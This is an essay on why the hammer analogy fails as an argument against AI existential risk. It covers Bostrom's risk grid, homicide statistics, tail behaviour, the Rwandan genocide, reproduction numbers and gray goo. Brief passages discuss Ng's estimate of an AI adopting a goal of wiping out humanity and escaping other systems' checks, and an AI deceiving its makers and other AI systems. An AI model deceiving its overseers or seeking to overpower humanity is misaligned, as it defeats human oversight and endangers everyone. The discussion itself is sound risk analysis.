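# Why hammers and other everyday technologies are not existential risks: scale, self-replication, irreversibility and the power to stop a harm

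## The hammer analogy and the reply to it

People use the hammer analogy to argue that some newer technology, in recent years usually artificial intelligence (AI), is not an existential risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Those who make the argument observe that ordinary objects such as hammers can kill and that almost anyone can buy them, yet nobody calls them a threat to the survival of the species. Critics usually reply that the number of owners matters less than whether a harm can copy itself, whether anyone can undo it and whether anyone can stop it. Both the analogy and the reply are common, and neither has a known author.

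In *If a hammer was like AI*, Per Axbom, who writes on digital ethics, reports a "familiar declaration" that AI is really no different from a hammer. Blair Fix, a scientist who publishes his research on the blog Economics from the Top Down, uses calculators instead in *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity*. He grants that calculators are dangerous because, combined with a knowledge of physics, they let armies aim their weapons precisely. But few people call calculators an existential risk, and he asks why anyone should say it of the "souped-up calculators" now sold as AI. A reviewer for Mind Matters (2025) similarly objected to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligent AI, that people may ruin themselves by misusing AI but could do that with any other tool. The phrase "just a tool" is also common. Brett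 Codes (2026), in *AI is not “just a tool”*, calls it a rote argument among software developers, and Frank Elavsky (2025), who studies tool-making, wrote *Stop saying that AI is just a tool* because he was weary of it.

People who say such things may be claiming that people, not their instruments, are to blame for what happens, or they may be making a claim about the size of the possible harm. The two claims are easy to confuse. Yossi Mekelberg, in *AI should be about humans harnessing machines*, holds that technology is morally neutral, but he also thinks a one-in-ten chance of extinction would be reason to stop and assess the risks. Axbom's complaint is also about blame. He accepts that AI is a tool but objects to the word "just", which he thinks helps makers escape accountability. The differences he lists (data taken without consent, bias, energy use, traumatised moderators) have no bearing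 on extinction.

Fix closes his essay by saying that the real risk with a hammer, a nuclear weapon or a chatbot is what people choose to do with it. This is defensible as a remark about blame, but it doesn't help in judging the size of the possible harm, because a nuclear weapon needs a human decision just as a hammer does, yet can destroy a city. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) has the same problem when it tells readers to worry about the humans and not the machines. It relies on researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, who studied how AI might contribute to extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They found that each route needs human action and that anyone attempting it would face significant constraints. Of these two findings, only the constraints are by themselves a reason to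 think extinction unlikely.

### The argument in steps

The claim about size is the one that matters here. Its sound part has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If wide distribution of something harmful were enough to make it an existential risk, hammers would be an existential risk.
2. Hammers are not an existential risk.
3. Therefore wide distribution of something harmful is not enough to make it an existential risk.

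Wide distribution means that very many people have access to a technology. The argument is valid, and probably nobody would reject either premise. Hammers are everywhere and a blow from one can kill, so they clearly meet the condition in the first premise. Nobody can describe how hammers would end the human species, which supports the second premise.

People who fear AI can accept all of this, because few of them rest their case on distribution alone. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* gives one argument that relies a good deal on access. Its first premise is that some technologies other than AI would pose a risk to humanity if anyone developed them, and the next two are that AI will speed up their development and widen access to them. The argument fails without the first premise. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues,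 2025) describes the same worry in more detail, with a scenario in which language models give people expert knowledge of deadly pathogens while gene synthesis grows cheaper, until a small group or even one person could make a devastating weapon. In both cases distribution raises the number of people who might do harm, but it doesn't determine the harm per use, meaning the damage one of them can do before anyone acts again, which is tiny for hammers by comparison.

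The trouble comes with a further step, which people often leave unspoken:

4. Therefore this new technology is not an existential risk either.

This would follow only if nobody had any reason besides wide distribution for thinking the technology an existential risk, but people do have other reasons in the case of AI, engineered viruses and nuclear weapons. Similarly, a doctor who points out that fever alone does not prove malaria has not shown that the patient is free of it.

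Many people who use the analogy probably intend it as a loose argument rather than a proof. They may be reasoning that hammers, calculators and many other inventions have not destroyed humanity, so the next invention probably won't either. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* sets AI beside the printing press, railways, cars, television, nuclear energy and recombinant DNA as an advance that needs sensible regulation, and dismisses the extinction scenario as a science fiction trope. This record is some evidence, but its weight depends on how closely the new invention resembles the old ones. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argues that before the middle of the twentieth century there were probably no significant existential risks apart from the impact of a large asteroid or comet. If he is right, most of the record comes from a time when no invention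 could have destroyed humanity. He adds that any species able to look back on its past must have survived it, so a history of survival is a poor guide to the odds of extinction.

The most careful form of the analogy is in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, a submission to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, in which the computer scientist compares AI models with electric motors. A motor of 100 horsepower can do more damage than one of 2 horsepower, but either could drive machinery in a bioweapons laboratory or help to steer a nuclear weapon. Ng therefore wants governments to regulate medical devices, biological products and weapons, but not motors or AI models. This is reasonable for a component that does nothing until somebody builds it into a product, provided regulators can see the product and act in time. But Ng also wants stricter rules for a company whose chatbot reaches 100 million people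 than for a research project with 100 users, because reach increases the harm a fault can do.

### What counts as an existential risk

The second premise is obvious for hammers, but less familiar things need a definition. Bostrom measures a risk along three dimensions. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which may be one person, a region or all of humanity. Intensity is how badly each member of the group would suffer. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it, while a terminal harm kills or permanently cripples them. For a single person, Bostrom's examples of terminal harm include death, severe and permanent brain injury and a life sentence in prison. He superimposes the third dimension, probability, on the other two.

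Scope and intensity together give a grid of six boxes. The examples below are Bostrom's, except for the killing with a hammer.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| One person | A stolen car | A fatal car crash; a killing with a hammer |
| A region | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| All of humanity | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

For the victim, a hammer killing is as severe as genocide or extinction, and it differs from them only in scope. The first half of the analogy, that hammers can kill, is therefore true but irrelevant, because every harm of this severity is terminal for someone. For hammer killings to reach a larger scope, either one act would have to reach a great many people or a great many acts would have to add up. Separate small killings do add up, but in a predictable, thin-tailed way that stays far below the scale of a species.

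The bottom right-hand box holds what Bostrom calls existential risks, which he defines as those where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the plainest case, but a collapse from which civilisation never recovered would also qualify, even if some people lived on.

Bostrom puts a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, in the box to its left, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He adds that endurable does not mean acceptable, and that such an event could be terminal for a persecuted people. Dangers of this size are usually called global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of serious harm on a world scale from which humanity might still recover. Many writers use the term more broadly and count existential risks as the worst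 kind of global catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues find that both critics and believers switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without saying which they mean. They would keep "existential" mainly for extinction, since that is what most people in the AI debate are arguing about. Mixing the terms weakens the hammer argument, because someone who shows that a technology could not kill everybody may go on to speak as if it could not kill a hundred million people. Someone who describes a terrible pandemic may also speak as if it would lead to human extinction. Hammers fall so far short of both levels of harm that the comparison doesn't help people tell them apart.

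Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some people at the time feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but in his view a risk depends on the best estimate of probability that people can make with what they know. People have used hammers for so long that no comparable doubt about them remains. A new technology has no such history, so some of its risk may reflect only what people don't yet know about it.

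Ng thinks this way of arguing proves too much. He says that most arguments for extinction by AI come down to "it could happen", and that he cannot disprove them, just as he cannot prove that our radio signals will not attract hostile aliens. He has a point, because Bostrom writes that nuclear war is an existential risk if we merely cannot rule out that it would cause extinction, and almost anything would meet that standard. The standard is usable only if one also asks how probable extinction is and how it would happen.

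Ng recommends this and gives an example. He puts the chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000, the chance that other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that it then gains the means at less than 1 in 100. Multiplied together, these give 1 in 10,000,000 over a century. He calls the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. The multiplication is also valid only if each later figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A system that had deceived its makers might well deceive other systems too, which would raise the second figure. Still, Ng is at least arguing for the missing premise, which the comparison with motors could not have supplied.

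### The reply, and two questions to ask of it

Critics of the analogy look for what hammers lack. Their reply, set out in the same way as the analogy, runs as follows:

1. A harm can threaten humanity as a whole when it is self-replicating, irreversible and unstoppable.
2. Harm done with hammers does not combine these properties.
3. The new technology does combine them, or may come to.
4. Therefore the safety of hammers is no evidence that the new technology is safe.

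Something self-replicates if it makes working copies of itself without a new human decision for each copy. A virus does this inside its host, but someone has to make each hammer and strike each blow. A harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it within a time that matters to the people it affects. It is unstoppable if the available means cannot halt it before the damage is done, which is a matter of degree and depends on who is defending. A death by hammer is as irreversible as any other death, so hammers have at least one of the three properties, although people often say they have none. This is why the second premise refers to a combination of properties.

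Individual writers tend to use one part of this reply or a different reply. The investor Elad Gil, in *AI safety technology vs species threats*, distinguishes AI as another tool, which people might misuse or have to switch off, from AI as a self-replicating form of life that would compete with humans. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, speaking at Davos in January 2026, based his reply on agency. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he described AI as a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. That ability distinguishes AI from a hammer and weakens the claim that only the human user matters. It does not settle the scale of the harm, because something that decides for itself, such as a guard dog, may still be able to do only limited harm.

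The reply needs only one relevant difference between hammers and the new technology to show that the analogy fails. To show that the technology is an existential risk, or to use the three properties as a general test, we also have to ask whether each property is necessary and whether it is sufficient. A property is necessary if nothing can be an existential risk without it, so one existential risk that lacks it would refute that claim. It is sufficient if everything that has it is an existential risk, which one harmless thing with the property would refute.

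Self-replication is neither sufficient nor necessary for an existential risk. The common cold replicates and humanity lives with it, while a large asteroid makes no copies of itself and Bostrom still lists an impact among the ways the species could end. Yet Fix relies on this property as heavily as his opponents do. He argues that without a body able to sustain and copy itself, AI poses an existential risk of "precisely zero", and that people can pull the plug on a program that goes wrong. He and his critics therefore largely agree on the criteria and disagree about whether machines meet them, which is a factual question about AI rather than about hammers. His condition is more plausible for machines acting alone than for weapons people control, since a government that launches missiles does not need them to reproduce.

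A harm must be irreversible to count as existential, but only because Bostrom's definition requires the loss to be permanent. Irreversibility is not sufficient, since any murder is irreversible too. Whether a technology can be recalled after its release, or the knowledge of how to build it erased, is a separate question, and a technology that cannot be recalled may still do little damage. Being unstoppable is not sufficient either, since the person under a falling hammer often cannot stop it. Whether it is necessary depends on whether "unstoppable" means that nobody could have stopped the harm or only that nobody did. For example, two governments might be fully able to prevent a nuclear war until the moment of launch and still fight it.

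Self-replication, irreversibility and unstoppable spread are not enough, even together, to make a technology an existential risk. Suppose somebody releases a new virus that spreads to every country, cannot be recalled or contained, and gives everyone a runny nose for two days every winter from then on. This virus has all three properties, but on Bostrom's grid it belongs with the thinning of the ozone layer, or somewhere milder, because its scope is global and its intensity is endurable. Anyone who calls a technology an existential risk because it has these properties must also show that the harm would be terminal once it had reached everyone.

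## Why millions of separate harms do not add up to extinction

Hammers are very common, and a death from a hammer attack is irreversible, but these deaths do not add up to an enormous total, for three reasons. A hammer blow hurts one person, or at most a few. Someone has to decide on each attack and carry it out by hand. And one attack does not normally cause another.

Murderers in the United States killed 283 people with "blunt objects (clubs, hammers, etc.)" in 2024, according to a copy of the FBI's weapons table in OpenCrime's *The Weapon Shift*. That is about 1.8 per cent of the 15,795 victims for whom the FBI had further details, a total given in its *Reported Crimes in the Nation Quick Stats* (2025). Hammers alone must account for less, since the category includes clubs, although the table omits victims about whom the police sent no details. For 2023, *Homicide Victimization in the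 United States, 2023* (Remrey, 2025), a bulletin of the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, estimates 19,800 victims, with a blunt instrument used in 2.0 per cent of cases, or about 400. Its figures allow for missing reports and include cases with more than one weapon, so the two numbers don't show that such killings fell. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) is more recent, but it groups blunt objects with other weapons.

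Most homicides of any kind have a single victim. Remrey counts 19,800 victims in 18,230 incidents, or fewer than 1.1 deaths per incident. Only about 70 incidents had four or more victims. Four in five of the deaths involved a firearm, which kills faster and from further away than a hammer, so the average for hammers is probably even lower. In England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics recorded 522 victims in 508 incidents in the year to March 2025.

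About half of those English and Welsh cases seem to have begun with a quarrel, an act of revenge or a loss of temper. Motives like these concern particular people and give nobody else a reason to kill. Revenge is a partial exception because one killing leads to another, but a feud usually stays within a few families or gangs. One person may also kill many times. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered patients one at a time over many years, and the police recorded 173 of his victims together in the figures for the year to March 2003.

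### A billion hammers

Suppose the world has a billion hammers, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being used to murder one person in a given year. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy. The expected number of deaths is a billion divided by a million, or 1,000 a year.

The actual number would vary around 1,000, by an amount that depends on whether the hammers are independent, meaning that knowing whether one has killed somebody gives no information about the others. If they are, the standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, is the square root of np(1 − p), where n is the number of hammers and p is the chance that each one kills somebody. Here it is about 32, so most years would have between 940 and 1,060 deaths.

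A year with 2,000 deaths or more would be extraordinarily unlikely. The Chernoff bound, a standard result in probability theory, gives an upper limit on the chance. Call the number of deaths X. Then for any positive number t,

P(X ≥ 2,000) ≤ (average of e^(tX)) / e^(2,000t)

This holds because e^(tX) is never negative and is at least e^(2,000t) whenever X reaches 2,000, so it cannot reach that level very often without pulling its own average up. For a single hammer, the average of the corresponding quantity is 1 − p + pe^t, which is no larger than e^(p(e^t − 1)). If the hammers are independent, the average for all of them together is the product of a billion such terms, which is at most e^(1,000(e^t − 1)). The limit is lowest when e^t equals 2, and it then becomes

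P(X ≥ 2,000) ≤ (e/4)^1,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10^−168

which is below 10^−167. For comparison, the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

Nobody can be that confident about real hammers, because the chance that one of the assumptions is wrong is far greater than 10^−167. The assumption to suspect is independence, since the calculation multiplies the billion terms together, which is valid only if they are independent.

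If the deaths are independent, the toll rises only in proportion to the number of hammers. Ten billion hammers would cause about 10,000 deaths a year, with a standard deviation of 100. That is 1 per cent of the total, compared with about 3 per cent for one billion hammers, so the toll becomes easier to predict in relative terms as it grows.

### Thin and fat tails

Statisticians would call the total in this example thin-tailed. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read, Douady and colleagues, 2014) explains the term by comparing body weight with wealth. Weight is thin-tailed because nobody weighs more than about ten average adults, so no one person makes much difference to the total weight of a large crowd. But a single person can be richer than the poorest two billion people put together, so one person could easily own nearly all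 of a crowd's wealth, which makes wealth fat-tailed. One event can outweigh all the others when harm is fat-tailed, but a large total of thin-tailed harm has to come from a great many events. It is practically impossible, for example, for one day to account for 99 per cent of a year's heart attacks.

The central limit theorem describes how sums of many independent quantities settle around their average, but it applies only if there is also a limit on how widely the individual quantities vary. Taleb and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they cite the theorem to claim that independent local effects guarantee a thin-tailed total. Earthquakes in distant countries are roughly independent, yet a single earthquake can kill more people than all the others in a decade. Hammers meet both conditions, because the harms they cause are independent and each one is small. A weapon that could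 kill a million people at once would fail the second condition, even if its owners acted independently.

Small harms also need not build up over time. Taleb and colleagues observe that anything that has lasted must be able to recover from small shocks, and that a big stone injures a person far more than pebbles of the same total weight thrown one after another. Humanity recovers from scattered deaths through births. The world has about 130 million births a year, so even a million hammer deaths a year would be less than 1 per cent of that number. The thousand deaths in the example could continue for as long as people make hammers and would hardly reduce the population.

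The paper is mainly about when to apply the precautionary principle, which requires people who want to do something that might severely harm the public to show first that it is safe. The paper reserves the principle for extreme cases, so it separates localised harm, which does not spread, from propagating harm, which spreads and causes widespread and irreversible damage. With localised harm, past data are usually a good guide and a miscalculation has limited consequences, so it makes sense to weigh harms against benefits. With propagating harm, clear evidence may arrive too late to be of use. The paper classes genetically modified crops as a source of propagating harm, which many biologists would dispute, but the harm from hammers is plainly localised.

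A harm can be ruinous but localised. *Ruin is forever* (Resilience, 2014), Kurt Cobb's summary of the paper, gives the example of an explosion at a fireworks factory. People in and around the factory might lose everything, but the explosion can't set off a chain reaction around the world.

Taleb and colleagues also answer an objection that closely resembles the hammer analogy, which is that nothing is ever totally safe, so anyone who took precaution seriously would stay at home and never cross a road. They reply first that people reduce the danger by looking for cars. Their second reply, which also applies to hammers, is that someone who steps out at the wrong moment and dies does not cause other people to do the same. In their words, "the error does not spread", and other people may even learn from it and take more care. Road deaths are therefore thin-tailed, and crossing a street does not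 risk human extinction.

The total can still be large. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, but next year's figure will be close to this year's. The answer also applies only to the crashes, and not to the exhaust that cars add to an atmosphere everybody shares. Still, it explains the mistake shared by the objector, who argues that precaution would forbid everything, and the person with the hammer, who argues that nothing calls for precaution. Both treat a risk to one person as if it were a small sample of a risk to everybody.

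Another objection is that anyone who insists that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence should act as if the Loch Ness monster exists, since nobody has proved that it doesn't. Taleb and colleagues reply that its existence affects no decision except whether to swim in the loch, and that even a real monster could do no harm outside it.

The reply concerns how far a harm can spread, not how likely it is, so it rules out fewer far-fetched dangers than one might think. There is about as much evidence for Ng's hostile aliens, whom our radio signals might attract, as for the Loch Ness monster, but the harm they could do would not be confined to one place. The only way to dismiss them is to argue that they are very unlikely to come. Hammers don't require that argument, because hammer murders will not end the species even though they are certain to happen every year.

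### When the uses are not independent

Murders are not independent even in ordinary years. The FBI estimates that murders in the United States fell by about 3,000, or 18.1 per cent, between 2024 and 2025. If each person had acted independently and everyone's chance of committing murder had stayed the same, a total of about 17,000 would have changed by only a hundred or two. Something must have changed the chances for many people at once. The same is true of 2020, when the murder rate rose from 5.0 to 6.6 per 100,000 people in one year.

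These shared influences invalidate the calculation above, but they are too weak to threaten a country, let alone the species. Over the twenty years to 2025, the American murder rate stayed between 4.1 and 6.6 per 100,000 people.

A stronger influence would have a different effect. Suppose that in the invented example, one year in a thousand, on average, has a war or a campaign of persecution that makes every hammer a thousand times more likely to kill. The expected number of deaths in such a year is a million, and all other years are unchanged.

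| Measure | Independent uses | A common cause one year in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per year | 1,000 | About 2,000 |
| Standard deviation | About 32 | About 31,600 |
| Chance of 2,000 or more deaths in a year | Below 10^−167 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The hammers and the harm per use are the same in both cases. But with the common cause, one bad year kills about as many people as the other 999 years together, as can happen when a total is fat-tailed. The danger would also be hard to see in advance, because someone who kept records for a century would have about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing a bad year and might well conclude that the uses were independent.

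Taleb and colleagues think something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis. Financial firms had become increasingly dependent on one another, so trouble at one could spread to the rest. But the data since the 1980s were so calm that economists called the period "the great moderation", and people who relied on those data missed the danger. Taleb and colleagues compare this reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving one round is no evidence that the game is safe.

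Even in the example's bad year, hammers kill only about one person in 8,000 worldwide. The example allows each hammer one victim a year, so the total would be a billion deaths if every hammer were used to kill. A real hammer can be used to kill repeatedly, so any limit on the number of deaths has to come from the people who would use hammers this way.

### Rwanda in 1994

The killings in Rwanda had a common cause of this kind. In about a hundred days between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists and the people they recruited killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. Many estimates are closer to 800,000, and some are higher. The killers mainly used machetes, along with clubs, hoes and other common tools. Rwandan farmers had worked with machetes every day before the genocide, and the threat to the Tutsi came from what people were preparing to do with them rather than from the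 tool itself.

The killing reached this scale because it was organised. On 6 April attackers shot down the plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana. Extremists in the army and the government then took control and murdered politicians who might have opposed them. Orders went out through the army and the civil administration, which reached every village, and local officials called men out to guard roadblocks and search for Tutsi. Identity cards recorded each person's ethnic group, so the men at a roadblock could pick out their victims. Jean Kambanda, the prime minister during the genocide, later pleaded guilty to genocide before a United Nations tribunal.

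The Interahamwe, a militia that grew out of the ruling party's youth wing, supplied men who had trained beforehand. Announcers on the radio station RTLM called Tutsi cockroaches, urged listeners to join the killing and sometimes read out the names of people to hunt down. The wide distribution of machetes did matter, because the organisers could count on most rural households already having a weapon. But machetes had been just as widespread in the years when few people used them to kill.

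Firearms mattered more in the genocide than people commonly think. Thousands of Tutsi took refuge together in churches, schools and stadiums, where men with machetes alone might not have overcome them. At many of these places, soldiers, police and militiamen attacked first with guns and grenades, and crowds with machetes and clubs then killed the survivors. On the hills of Bisesero, in the west of the country, Tutsi held off their attackers for weeks with stones and spears, until a much larger force with firearms arrived in May and killed most of them. The killers used simple tools to murder a great many of the victims, but in places like these they needed better weapons to break the resistance first.

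Two of the three facts that limit the harm from hammers still held in Rwanda. Each blow hit one person, and somebody had to strike it. The death toll was high mainly because so many people took part, rather than because their tools were powerful. The political scientist Scott Straus has estimated that roughly 200,000 people joined in the killing, an average of two to four deaths each, although some soldiers and militiamen killed far more.

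The third fact, that one misuse does not cause another, did not hold here. The same orders, broadcasts and threats reached great numbers of people at once. Killings also led to further killings, because men who had taken part pressed their neighbours to join them, and those who held back risked punishment or suspicion. This was a kind of spread, but unlike the self-replication of a virus, it needed another person to carry out each further killing.

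Bostrom classes genocide as local in scope because it does not strike all of humankind, and terminal in intensity because it can wipe out a people, as happened to several Native American nations. The Rwandan genocide fits "local" better than "terminal". The killers meant to leave no Tutsi alive and murdered perhaps three-quarters of those in the country. They wiped out many whole families and communities, but the Tutsi survived as a people.

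"Local" may seem a strange word for such an event. Bostrom acknowledges how tragic such disasters are for the people they strike, but writes that for humankind as a whole even the world wars were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they did not significantly change the total of human suffering or happiness, or the long-term fate of the species. Even so, the grid does not rank harms by how much they matter or how urgently other people ought to stop them.

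The killing in Rwanda was also limited to the areas its organisers controlled. The Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel army of mostly Tutsi exiles, defeated the government's forces and held most of the country by mid-July. The organisers could no longer give orders in the areas they had lost, and they had never been able to give them outside Rwanda.

Simple tools could still do harm on a world scale. Rwanda had about 7 million people, so the killers murdered between 7 and 11 per cent of the population in a hundred days. If the same thing happened in every country at once, between 600 and 900 million people would die. That would be a global catastrophe by any definition, and the world already has enough machetes and hammers for it. But there is no single cause that could set off such killings everywhere. No government or militia commands people in every country, and a government that began such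 a campaign at home would face foreign rivals with strong reasons to resist it.

Extinction would be harder still, because the killers are human too. They would have to keep obeying until they had killed their own families and then one another, and they would have to find everyone who had fled to an island or a forest. People organised around a common cause can use tools that normally kill a few hundred people a year to murder a large part of a nation, but only as far as their organisers' authority extends. This requires large numbers of people who are willing to keep killing by hand, and it is very hard to see how anyone could find enough of them to kill everyone.

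## Self-replication and how one release can become a global harm

Every killing in Rwanda needed somebody to carry it out, so the organisers had to recruit many people. Some other harms need only one human act to start them. Someone could release a contagious virus and do nothing more, and strangers on another continent might still die of it.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time, argued in the Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines pose a new kind of threat because they can copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, but "one bot can become many".

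Joy also worried about who would have access to such technologies. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to be large. He expected the newer technologies to let small groups and even individuals cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work.

Wide distribution matters more for self-replicating agents than for hammers. A thousand more hammer owners would hardly change the death toll, because each adds only a small risk. But if a single release can start a global epidemic, every person capable of a release adds another chance of one starting. If a thousand people each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of starting an epidemic in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 per cent.

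Joy's contrast between bombs and things that copy themselves is less clear inside a bomb, because a nuclear explosion also depends on very fast copying. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, which can split further nuclei. About 80 doublings are enough to split a kilogram of uranium, and they take around a millionth of a second. Then the core blows apart and the reaction stops. It can't continue outside the bomb because there is no bomb-grade uranium there, whereas Joy feared things that could keep copying themselves with whatever they found around them.

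### Copying and mass production

Unlike self-replication, mass production needs fresh human decisions to continue. Somebody has to choose to make each batch of hammers, even though a blacksmith may use one hammer to forge the head of the next. People mine the ore, run the furnace and shape the handles only while they expect to sell the result, and if they all stopped work, the number of hammers would stop rising that day. Mass production can still be faster than self-replication, since a factory can make a million hammers in less time than a pair of elephants takes to produce a calf.

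Wheat and chain letters are borderline cases of self-replication because they depend largely on people to spread. Wheat makes its own seed, but farmed varieties hold on to the ripe grain instead of scattering it, so they grow mainly where people sow them. A chain letter spreads only if each recipient decides to send it on. Computer worms fit the definition better because once someone writes the program, it finds other machines and installs itself on them.

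Joy thought that copying between computers could at worst disable a machine or a network, and that copying in the physical world was much more dangerous. His view of the harm from computer copying now looks too mild. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The harm was global but endurable. Technicians repaired or replaced the computers, and the worm never came close to threatening humanity.

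### The arithmetic of R

Epidemiologists measure how well an infection spreads by its reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases each case produces before it ends. A case is usually an infected person, but the same arithmetic works for burning houses or machines that build machines.

Suppose a release creates one case, and call the average number of cases it leads to in all T. The first case produces R others on average, and each of those leads to T cases in its turn, so T = 1 + RT. If R is below 1, this gives

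T = 1/(1 − R)

If R is above 1, the formula no longer applies, because the expected number of cases grows with each generation. This growth can continue until hosts, material or energy run out. But even with R above 1, the spread may die out early by chance, for example if the first infected person happens to stay at home.

| R | Average total from one release | Chance that the spread dies out early |
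|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Certain |
| 0.9 | 10 | Certain |
| 0.99 | 100 | Certain |
| 1.1 | No limit until something runs out | About 82% |
| 1.5 | No limit until something runs out | About 42% |
| 2 | No limit until something runs out | About 20% |

The last column assumes that the number of new cases caused by each case follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent chance events. The spread dies out only if every chain of infection started by a new case dies out, so q, the probability that the spread dies out, satisfies q = e^(−R(1 − q)).

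Most releases of a replicator with an R of 1.1 die out, but after ten such releases the chance that at least one has taken hold is about 86 per cent. Several failed releases therefore do not show that the replicator is safe. Because only a few releases spread, the harm can be fat-tailed, and one release may do more damage than all the others together.

For hammers, R is close to zero. If one killing in ten provoked a revenge killing, R would be 0.1, and each original killing would lead to about 1.1 deaths, including the first. Revenge is not self-replication, because it needs a human decision each time, but the same formula applies.

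When R is above 1, the number of copies can become very large. A single copy that keeps doubling passes eight billion, roughly the number of people alive, after 33 doublings. R alone does not determine how long this takes. Some bacteria can double in 20 minutes under ideal conditions, and at that rate 33 doublings take 11 hours. They take five and a half months if each doubling takes five days, and more than eight centuries if each takes 25 years. A defender would have almost no time to act in the first case but plenty in the last.

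### What lowers R

Nothing keeps doubling forever. For an infection, R is the average number of people each sick person infects. It is roughly the number of contacts a sick person has each day, multiplied by the chance that a contact passes on the infection and the number of days the person stays infectious. Ten contacts a day, a 5 per cent chance and four days give an R of 2. If isolation, masks, a quick cure or anything else more than halves one of these numbers, R falls below 1 and the outbreak shrinks.

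R also falls without intervention, because fewer people are left to infect. For a disease with a starting R of 2, it falls to 1 once half the population is immune. Cases then begin to decline, although people who are still ill go on infecting others for a while. In the simplest epidemic model, about 80 per cent of the population eventually catches such a disease. With a starting R of 5, fewer than one person in a hundred escapes infection, but in a world of eight billion that is still more than 50 million people. The model assumes that everybody mixes with everybody else, so islands and remote villages would probably do better than it predicts.

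A disease that passes only from person to person spreads less easily as people become scarce, so it may disappear before it reaches the last survivors. An organism that can also live in soil, water or other animals does not have this limitation.

### Harmless replicators, fires and the atmosphere

Humanity can live with many replicators besides the common cold, and people depend on many of them. Yeast multiplies in dough until the oven kills it. Wheat covers more than 200 million hectares and feeds billions of people. An R above 1 shows that something can become common, but not how it will then affect people.

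Harmful replicators also have limits. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in the Australian colony of Victoria, released about two dozen rabbits so he could shoot them for sport. Within about 70 years rabbits had spread over most of the continent, where they stripped pastures and helped drive native animals to extinction. But the sea confined the damage to Australia, and the human population kept growing.

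Matches are a harder case than hammers. They are cheap, very common and harmless in nearly every use, but one match can start a process that continues by itself. A burning house can set fire to the houses beside it without anyone deciding to spread the fire. In October 1871 a fire that began in or near a barn in Chicago burned for about two days, killed roughly 300 people and left around 100,000 homeless. Nobody has established what started it, but something as small as a match would have been enough. Many of the city's buildings were wooden, the weather had been dry, and a strong wind carried burning debris ahead of the flames, so each burning building set fire to more than one other on average.

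The fire died down when it reached Lake Michigan and the thinly built land to the north, and rain fell. Using a match usually does no harm but very occasionally destroys a large part of a city, so the harm per use is far more fat-tailed than for a hammer. But a fire needs fuel close by, and fields, rivers and oceans separate cities, so ordinary fire cannot spread from one match to the whole world.

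During the Second World War, physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had to consider a reaction that would have no such gaps to stop it. Edward Teller had suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy from each fusion might then heat the surrounding air until more nuclei fused, spreading the reaction around the planet.

In a 1946 Los Alamos report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of hot air with the energy that the region would lose as radiation. They found that the losses were larger at every temperature, so R was below 1 and the reaction would die out. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

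Joy repeats a story that a revised calculation had put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, before Teller dismissed the danger entirely. The number is doubtful. It seems to come from a 1959 interview that the physicist Arthur Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck, and Hans Bethe, who had checked the physics during the war, later insisted that igniting the atmosphere was impossible. Because physicists could describe exactly how the harm would spread, they could also work out that it wouldn't. The episode is therefore a good example of how to deal with worries about new technology, though it is sometimes used to mock the people who raise them.

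### Gray goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In his example, one such machine sits in a bottle of chemicals and copies itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion machines after ten hours, or 36 doublings. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if the chemicals did not run out long before then.

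Drexler mainly feared machines that could copy themselves outside a bottle of supplied chemicals. He thought artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day might crowd out real plants, and tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat anything might turn the living world to dust within days. This scenario became known as gray goo. Drexler warned that such replicators "could easily be too tough, small, and rapidly spreading to stop" if people made no preparation.

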